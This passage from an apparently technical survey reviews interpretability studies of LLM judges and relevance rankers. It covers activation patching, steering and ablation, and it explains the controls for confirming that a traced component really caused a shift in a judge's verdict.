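Mukherjee and Sitaram tested similar interventions on 41 judges, mainly in pairwise comparisons. They found a direction in each judge's residual stream that encodes its preference for longer answers. Removing it changed the measured preference from 0.41 to −0.11. The judges did not agree with people any more often afterwards, so removing a bias does not by itself make a judge more accurate. Steering along such directions flipped about 67% of verdicts.

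The preference for an answer in a certain position depended partly on a small set of attention heads. Switching off the most important ones reduced the preference by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark reduced the preference by 51% on others, which suggests that these heads handle position in general, not just on one set of questions.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives an example of steering at a more natural strength, in which Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two sentences. The researchers scaled the steering vector so that a strength of 1 matched the difference between a run on similar sentences and a run on dissimilar ones. Adding it at a single head in layer 45 changed the rating from 3 to 4 at a strength between 0.5 and 1. This is only one illustrated case, but because the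 change was no larger than the difference between those runs, it is better evidence that the head matters in normal use than an effect that needs an extreme strength.

### Judging whether a document answers a query

Search systems also use language models to judge whether a document is relevant to a query. Liu, Mao and Wen (2025), in *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, patched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 queries, each with one relevant and one irrelevant document. The model was asked either whether a document answered the query or whether the first of two documents was more relevant than the second, and had to answer "yes" or "no".

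For single documents, they replaced the whole document between the two runs, because they thought changing a few words would rarely make a document irrelevant. The runs therefore differ in subject, vocabulary and style. The results show which parts of the prompt matter at which depth, but not which features of the document the model responded to.

Restoring MLP outputs at the document's positions had its largest effect in the earliest layers. The instruction's positions mattered most in the middle layers, and the last position mattered most from layer 15 onwards. Attention at layer 15 had the largest effect at that position, 0.35 for single documents. One head in layer 31 seems to write the answer directly, because applying the unembedding matrix to its output gives "yes" or "no" as the top token.

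Liu and colleagues then replaced the outputs of selected heads with their average values and measured accuracy with the F1 score, which reflects both missed documents and false alarms.

| Heads replaced | F1, one document | F1, two documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 80 random heads | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 20 most important at the document | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 20 most important at the last position | 0.55 | 0.62 |
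| 80 most important at four parts of the prompt | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Replacing 80 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced its performance to chance. This shows that the model needs some of those heads for the task, but not that they judge relevance. Any yes-or-no question would require heads that produce "yes" or "no", and most of the drop came from replacing heads at the last position, where the model produces its answer. Replacing heads at the document's positions had little effect, perhaps because other heads carry the same information.

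In a pilot test, Liu and colleagues asked the model to name the better document instead of answering "yes" or "no". Results for the early layers were similar under both formats, and clear differences appeared only at the last position in later layers. *Judge Circuits* similarly reports that tasks share components, while each reply format has a separate output branch. If this division holds more widely, editing the reply format and editing the judged text would affect different parts of a judge.

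Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers*, kept the document and query fixed and changed only the judge's role. Their template uses an adjective, a modal verb and an adverb to describe a search assistant. For example, a "capable" assistant that can rank passages "carefully" might become an "unreliable" one that can rank them "wrongly". The prompts differ by at most three words and always have the same number of tokens.

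These small changes had large effects. On one collection of queries, ranking quality ranged from 0.094 to 0.555, on a scale from 0 to 1, across different negative descriptions. Patching showed that information about the role stayed at the role's own words in the lower layers, partly reached the instruction in the middle layers, and then moved to the last position. Restoring the document's or the query's positions had almost no effect, although both come after the role in the prompt and could have picked up information about it. The role therefore seems to change how the model answers rather than how it reads the document.

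Restoring the adverb alone had more effect than restoring the adjective alone, and the modal verb hardly mattered. This may be because an adverb such as "wrongly" works as an instruction. If a model is told to rank passages wrongly and answers "no" for a relevant document, it is doing what the prompt asks, so not every such change should count as a failure of the judge.

### What recurs and what differs

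The studies differ greatly in how much they change between the two runs.

| Study | What changes | Minimal edit? |
|---|---|---|
| Vasava and Jiang | One error in a summary | Yes, except when clauses or sentences move |
| Wang and colleagues | Up to three words in the judge's role | Nearly |
| Xu and colleagues | An added note or prefix, or a reworded answer | Only between the two versions of a note or prefix |
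| Liu and colleagues | A whole document, or the order of two documents | No |

Despite these differences, the same broad sequence appears in all three patching studies. Early layers process the changed text at its own position, attention in the middle layers moves information towards the end of the prompt, and late layers turn it into a digit or a "yes". Attention brings the information to the last position at similar depths: at layers 13 to 15 in Themis, most strongly at layer 15 in Liu and colleagues' study, and through heads in layers 13 and 14 in Wang and colleagues'.

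This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three results come from Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters. Llama-3-8B also shows the layer-13 attention without any training as a judge, so these models may move information to the end of a prompt at this depth whatever the task. The depth differs in other models. In Qwen2.5-7B, information about the role began to move on only around layer 20, while Mistral-7B combined role and instruction earlier and over more layers. Across many judges, Mukherjee and Sitaram found that the median depth for flipping a verdict was equivalent to about layer 19 of 32.

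For rubric scoring, Mukherjee and Sitaram found that a patch reliably flips the verdict only in the last tenth of the model. Vasava and Jiang, who reported the early transfer in Themis, measured partial recovery from restoring one component. Both results can be true, because some information can arrive at layer 13 long before restoring it is enough to change the printed rating.

The late layers vary most between models. On both sets of summaries, the final MLP adds to the change in Themis and opposes it in Prometheus. If a late component causes a shift in one judge, a tester therefore has little reason to expect the same component to do so in another.

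The studies also do not trace how edits that should not affect the verdict pass through a judge. Vasava and Jiang traced a path through the judge, but only for errors that should lower the rating. Xu and colleagues tested cues that should make no difference and found directions that move the score, but did not trace how the cues reach those directions. None of the edits in the table is a stray space or a missing full stop, so the path such an edit takes through a judge is still unknown.

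## Checking that the traced step caused the shift

A trace ends in a claim such as "heads in layer 14 lowered the rating because the two casualty figures disagree". A patch with a large effect is good evidence that the heads affect the rating, but weak evidence that they do so because of the disagreement. The checks in the table test both parts of the claim, starting with the one that takes the least effort.

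| Check | In the fire example | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Random components | Patch equally many random heads from the same layers | Any disturbance of that size would move the rating |
| A donor run with the same form but different content | Patch from a run on another article and summary | The patch works for a reason unrelated to the figures |
| Separate pairs for choosing and testing | Choose the heads on some articles and measure their effect on others | The heads looked important by luck |
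| Another edit of the same kind | Change 8 to 80 in a summary about a flood | The trace holds for one text only |
| A repair | Fix the step and rerun all pairs, including the should-shift pairs | The step wasn't the cause, or the fix made the judge less responsive in general |

### Random components of equal size

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) used this control throughout *How VLMs Plan What's Next*. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a named shape. In 85.9% of cases, copying the outputs of 16 attention heads from another run made the model answer from the panel it had located in that run. With 16 random heads from the same layers, this happened in at most 0.1% of cases. Using the same layers matters because heads at some depths have more effect than others.

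For steering, the control is a random vector of the same length, which Xu and colleagues also used. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) studied models that complete three-word patterns in which the last word repeats the first or the second. With no examples in the prompt, Gemma 2 2B followed the first pattern 1% of the time. Adding a vector taken from runs with ten examples raised this to 86%, while random vectors of the same length gave 0.5%.

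When the gap is smaller, one random set isn't enough. If the chosen heads have a larger effect than each of 99 random sets, the probability that this happened by luck is 1 in 100.

### A donor with the same form but different content

Setting a component to zero can change the output more than setting random components to zero, even if the component carries no information about the content of the text. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found 12 such neurons (single units inside an MLP) in Qwen3-0.6B on questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from questions about other countries barely changed the preference. Those values were nearly the same on every question, so setting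 them to zero had removed a constant that the model needs, but no detectable information about the country. Vasava and Jiang also switched off heads by setting their outputs to zero, so the effect they measured may likewise come from removing a constant.

In the fire example, the tester can use two donor runs on a different article, about a flood. The casualty figure in the summary matches the article in the first run but not in the second. The tester patches the component's activation from each donor into the run on the fire summary that wrongly gives 21 injured. If the component signals whether figures match, the patch from the first donor should raise the rating and the patch from the second should not. If both raise it, the effect has nothing to do with matching figures. If neither does, the component may carry something specific to the fire article, such as the number 12.

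A donor run with different content can also show how much of an effect comes from disruption alone. Yavuz asked three small models questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a run that asked only for the main character usually made the models answer "Simba". Copying them from an unrelated question still reduced the preference for the right answer by about half as much.

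Wessel used donor prompts that shared the target prompt's pattern but none of its words. For one group of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, these donors worked as well as donors with the same words, and both raised accuracy to 83% on prompts with one example. They had 69% of the same-word donors' effect in Gemma 2 2B and about half in Qwen3-4B. The heads in Llama therefore seem to carry the pattern itself, while those in the other two models also seem to carry something about the words.

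Gandikota and colleagues built their pairs so that each kind of information a patch could carry would produce a different letter. Patching the model's last position before the answer had no effect up to layer 20. At layers 23 to 29, it made the model read its own image at the other run's location, and from layer 30 it copied the other run's letter. A tester can check a judge in a similar way by reversing the rating scale in the donor run. Suppose the judge gives the faulty fire summary a 2 on the normal scale, and the donor run gives an accurate summary a 1 on a scale where 1 is best. If the patched rating is 1, the patch copied the digit. If it is 5, the patch carried the assessment that the summary is accurate. If it stays at 2, the patch had no effect.

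### New pairs and other edits

Searching many components makes some look important by chance. Suppose none of a judge's 1,024 heads has any effect, and their measured effects vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. The head with the highest measured effect will still typically show about 0.03. On new pairs, its measured effect will average zero.

Gandikota and colleagues tried all 1,152 heads on 200 pairs, used another 100 pairs to decide how many of the best heads to keep, and reported results on 500 pairs they had not used in either step. When testing evaluators, it is best to keep all edits of the same article in one set.

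The test pairs also need enough variety. Yavuz applied each group of 12 neurons to reworded versions of the question on which it was chosen. The subsets of neurons with the largest effects were almost the same as before, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. But on different questions, the group's median effect fell from 1.5–1.9 times the model's original preference for the right answer to 0.09–0.18 times. A tester who had tried only rewordings would have thought the result was general. Rewording the summary is therefore too easy a test for the fire judge, and the tester should also change a number in a summary of another article.

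### Repair as a test

If a trace is right, fixing the step it names should remove the unwanted shift. The fix may be a new parser, a reworded prompt or, in an open model, replacing the output of certain heads with their average over ordinary runs. The tester then reruns every pair. Suppose the heads cause the rating to change when a full stop is missing, and that the tester tries two repairs:

| Invented results | Should-hold pairs with the same verdict | Should-shift pairs with the expected change |
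|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 94% | 70% |
| Repair A | 98% | 69% |
| Repair B | 99% | 35% |

Repair B looks better on the should-hold pairs, but it has made the judge miss half of the errors it used to catch. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that removing a bias doesn't always improve accuracy, so the tester should also compare the judge's ratings of unedited texts with human ratings before and after the repair.

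A repair can succeed even if the trace didn't find the cause. For example, rounding every expected rating to a whole number would hide the effect of many missing full stops, although rounding didn't cause it. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues in which the best place to change a fact stored in a language model was often not where tracing had located it. One safeguard is to apply the same kind of repair to a component that wasn't identified in the trace. If that works equally well, the success of the original repair is no evidence that the trace was correct.

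### When other components compensate

A correct trace can fail these checks, and an incorrect one can pass some of them. One reason is *self-repair*, in which the rest of the model makes up for a removed component. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers while a model recalled facts and found that another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for single attention heads across ordinary text and found that the model partly made up for the loss of many heads in later layers.

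Some of this compensation may occur because other components stop counteracting the removed ones, rather than because of any repair. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied the "John and Mary" sentences, in which a few heads of GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output. Two other heads, which normally make that name less likely, accounted for 39% of the compensation when the researchers removed the copying heads. For example, if the copying heads add 3.0 to the logit difference and the opposing heads subtract 1.0 in response, removing the copying heads also removes the subtraction. The logit difference then falls by 2.0 instead of 3.0, which looks like repair of a third of the loss even though no reserve component became active.

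*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this opposition is a permanent link between components that exists even in the undisturbed model. On the "John and Mary" task, all seven heads that followed its proposed rule were counterweights of this kind. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for real backups. It removes the three main copying heads, then measures how much the importance of each remaining head increases. This separated eight known backup heads from the others with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.60 for removing heads one at a time from the intact model.

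On both accounts, a head may contribute substantially to the rating in the normal run even if removing it hardly changes the rating. The tester should therefore remove the strongest candidate heads together as well as separately.

### Redundant information

Information can also reach the output by several routes at once, with no component reacting to the removal of another. Gandikota and colleagues identified 32 heads that retrieve the letter from the image just before the model answers. When they blocked these heads' access to the image, 88.2% of the answers survived, so the heads would have seemed almost irrelevant from this test alone. But the letter had also reached the positions between the name of the shape and the answer. When the researchers blocked this second route as well, only 2.6% of the answers survived.

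Hochman and colleagues searched for such alternatives in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 factual prompts for each model, including "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They replaced the activations at the positions of her name with those from a prompt about Bill Gates, in as many layers as they could while the model still answered "German". The layers they left unchanged form a path that is enough to retrieve the fact. When they let the search continue into deeper layers, it found a different path for 80.1% of the prompts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. In Llama, the alternative paths had 9.5 layers on average, compared with 5.9 for the first ones. For about a third of the prompts, the beginning of one path worked with the end of the other.

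The search was greedy, so there may be more paths than it found. Hochman and colleagues also point out that the model may never use the deeper paths in a normal run, so a path that can produce an answer under patching may not be the one that produced it originally. Even if a tester shows that layers 20 to 25 of a judge can detect a wrong casualty figure by themselves, the detection in the actual run may have happened in layer 13.

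### Patches that work through an unused route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov and colleagues, uses a small network to show how a patch can work through a route that no normal input activates. A numerical example can imitate it. An input x sets three units to

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x,

and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but is always zero. Only the third does any work.

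Suppose we run the network with x = 1 and patch in activations from a run with x = 5, but only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The two runs differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of that difference along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0). The units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the x = 5 run. Copying h₁ and h₂ completely would instead give (5, 0, 1) and leave the output at 1, because h₂ is zero in both runs. The matching output is therefore not good evidence that the network stores x along this direction.

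This risk arises when a tester patches or steers along one direction inside an activation, especially a direction found by searching for the largest effect. The tester can check for it by patching the whole activation at the same place. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports results from one of Makelov and colleagues' experiments on the "John and Mary" sentences. Patching along one direction in an MLP layer lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP raised it by 8%. Such a gap suggests this problem but doesn't prove it, because a direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine also had a larger effect than the whole activation.

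In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it can also cover intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues saw in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its directions.

To address the dispute, Liu and Chen planted hidden routes in four language models. The routes were inactive on all the test prompts, so they knew exactly which patches depended on them. With the routes in place, they trained a search for an effective direction on sentences that continue with "he" or "she". For the three kinds of route that push individual units outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the search's successes went through the planted route. So a search will take such a route if one exists and is easy to use, but planting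 routes can't show how often they arise naturally.

Checking whether a patched activation looks normal can identify patches that need examining, but it can't show that a patch is safe to trust. Nadaf's library for reward models uses Mahalanobis distance to flag activations that lie far from those in normal runs. When Liu and Chen used this measure to pick out successes that depended on a planted route, its AUC ranged from 0.28 to 0.82, depending on the model, task and type of route. By another measure, the distance to the nearest normal activation, the misleading patches on the "he" or "she" task looked more normal than the genuine ones.

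### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even without any of these faults, a trace may be only one of several that fit the behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough that every candidate explanation could be listed. Several different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour with no error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) also found two circuits in a language model that both performed the "John and Mary" task with perfect accuracy but overlapped by only 4.1%.

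*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much the result depends on the analyst's choices. It searched for circuits in GPT-2 small on the same task under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and summarized each of the 7,561 resulting circuits in a short statement of its size and the layers it mainly uses. The statements disagreed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement described a large circuit in the early layers, and the next most common described a small circuit in the late layers. When every search used the same measure of the output, 59.4% of pairs still disagreed.

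Much of this disagreement is about the circuit's size, which depends partly on where the analyst sets the threshold. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only by the layers they use, the disagreement fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The searches therefore do better than chance, but they are less reliable than a single circuit diagram suggests. Mahale also tested whether the different circuits behaved alike, as they might if they described the same mechanism in different terms, and found almost no agreement beyond chance (a kappa of 0.015). The study covers one old model and one task, and its searches used gradient-based approximations, so full patching may give more consistent results.

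Yavuz's study suggests that tracing is more likely to have several answers when the model's preference is weak. For each group of 12 neurons, he tested all 4,096 subsets. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the model's answer in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only weakly preferred the right answer, and in 4 of the 13 where it strongly preferred it. He chose the dividing line between weak and strong after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs confirmation. It is plausible for judges too, because if "4" is barely ahead of "3", many small interventions will reverse their order. Tracing the change in the logit difference avoids some of this problem, since it doesn't depend on whether the printed rating flips.

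A tester can guard against these problems by choosing the output measure and threshold before the search, then repeating the search with a reasonable alternative. Only components that appear both times belong in the explanation.

### Internal changes without a change in output

An activation that differs between the original and edited runs did not necessarily cause the shift in output, because much can change inside a model without changing its answer. For example, ordinary typos can change the output of a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, while the model's behaviour changes little.

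Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for hidden changes by splitting a model's score for the correct answer into *interactions*, the effects of particular combinations of words. In "He is a green hand", for instance, "green" and "hand" together suggest a beginner, which neither word does alone. If v is the model's score with only the listed words visible, the interaction between the two is

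I(green, hand) = v(green, hand) − v(green) − v(hand) + v(neither).

For larger sets of words, the formula adds and subtracts the scores for all their subsets in the same way. The interactions of all sets add up exactly to the score for the full text.

One of their questions asks which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the prompt template switched the model's answer from right to wrong. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the one between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. This suggests the model was no longer properly accounting for the negation. In other examples, the answer stayed the same after a change to the template, but 60% to 80% of the important interactions were unstable, meaning they reversed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. Across 50 open models, this instability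 was lower in larger models and in those fine-tuned to follow instructions.

A judge may therefore have come close to changing its verdict on a should-hold pair even if the verdict stayed the same. But these interactions are computed by masking words and recording the output, so they describe how the model would respond to incomplete versions of the text and don't measure its layers. An interaction can also be unstable without mattering much, since a small absolute change is enough to halve a modest effect.

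### Features that track the form of an answer

The label on an internal feature can be wrong as well. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, looked for features of good reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B. They took 1,000 pieces of reasoning with high rewards and 1,000 with low rewards, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations. They then selected features that separated the two groups. On the silhouette score, where 1 is perfect separation and 0 is none, the selected features reached 0.79, compared with 0.005 for all 16,384. A high score was almost guaranteed, because the researchers selected and scored the features on the same examples.

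The two groups also differed in form. The high-reward texts had a median length of 1,211 words, compared with 453 for the others. The final answer was boxed in 99% of the high-reward texts and 69% of the others, and the reasoning section was properly closed in 100% and 83%, respectively. A classifier using only these three properties had an AUC of 0.70, and one using the words of the text reached 0.75 on new examples. The researchers conclude that the features mostly track whether a solution is complete.

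That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence, because the word-based classifier did almost as well after the words related to answer format were removed. Other vocabulary must therefore separate the groups too, and some of it may reflect real differences in reasoning. The results also come from single runs without any interventions. They do show that the separation can be explained without assuming a feature for good reasoning.

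The same confusion could arise in a reward model or judge, particularly since some reward models already score boxed answers higher. Minimal pairs can test for it. In the first pair, the tester makes one step of a solution wrong but keeps the length, the box and the closing words. In the second, the tester removes only the box. A feature for sound reasoning should respond to the first edit but not the second.

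### What a trace in an open model shows about a closed one

Activation patching isn't possible through an ordinary API, so a tester might trace a shift in an open judge and assume that a closed judge works the same way. Comparisons between open models give some idea of how reliable that assumption is.

Broad sequences seem to carry over between models better than details do. Wessel found the same three stages in models from three families, although tests using donors with different words showed that one stage was more abstract in Llama than in the other two. Gandikota and colleagues found the main groups of heads in Qwen3-VL models from 2 to 32 billion parameters. On seven questions that all three of Yavuz's models could answer, patching 12 neurons changed six answers in each model. But two separate subsets of neurons could each change the answer to only one question in one model, compared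 with four and five in the others. In the judge models, the last MLP layer strengthens the change in rating in Themis and opposes it in Prometheus. All of these models are much smaller than the leading closed ones.

A trace in an open model therefore can't locate a layer or head in a closed one, but it can supply a prediction to test. Suppose an open judge lowers its rating for the faulty fire summary because certain heads compare the summary's figure with the article's. If a closed judge also compares the figures, it should restore the rating when the tester changes the article's figure to 21 as well, and it should rate the two summaries alike when the article is missing. The explanation doesn't apply to a closed judge that does neither. Even if the judge does both, it may be using a different internal mechanism.

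A fix also has to be retested. If the fix found with the open judge was a new instruction to check every figure against the article, testing the closed judge on the should-shift pairs will show whether it follows that instruction.
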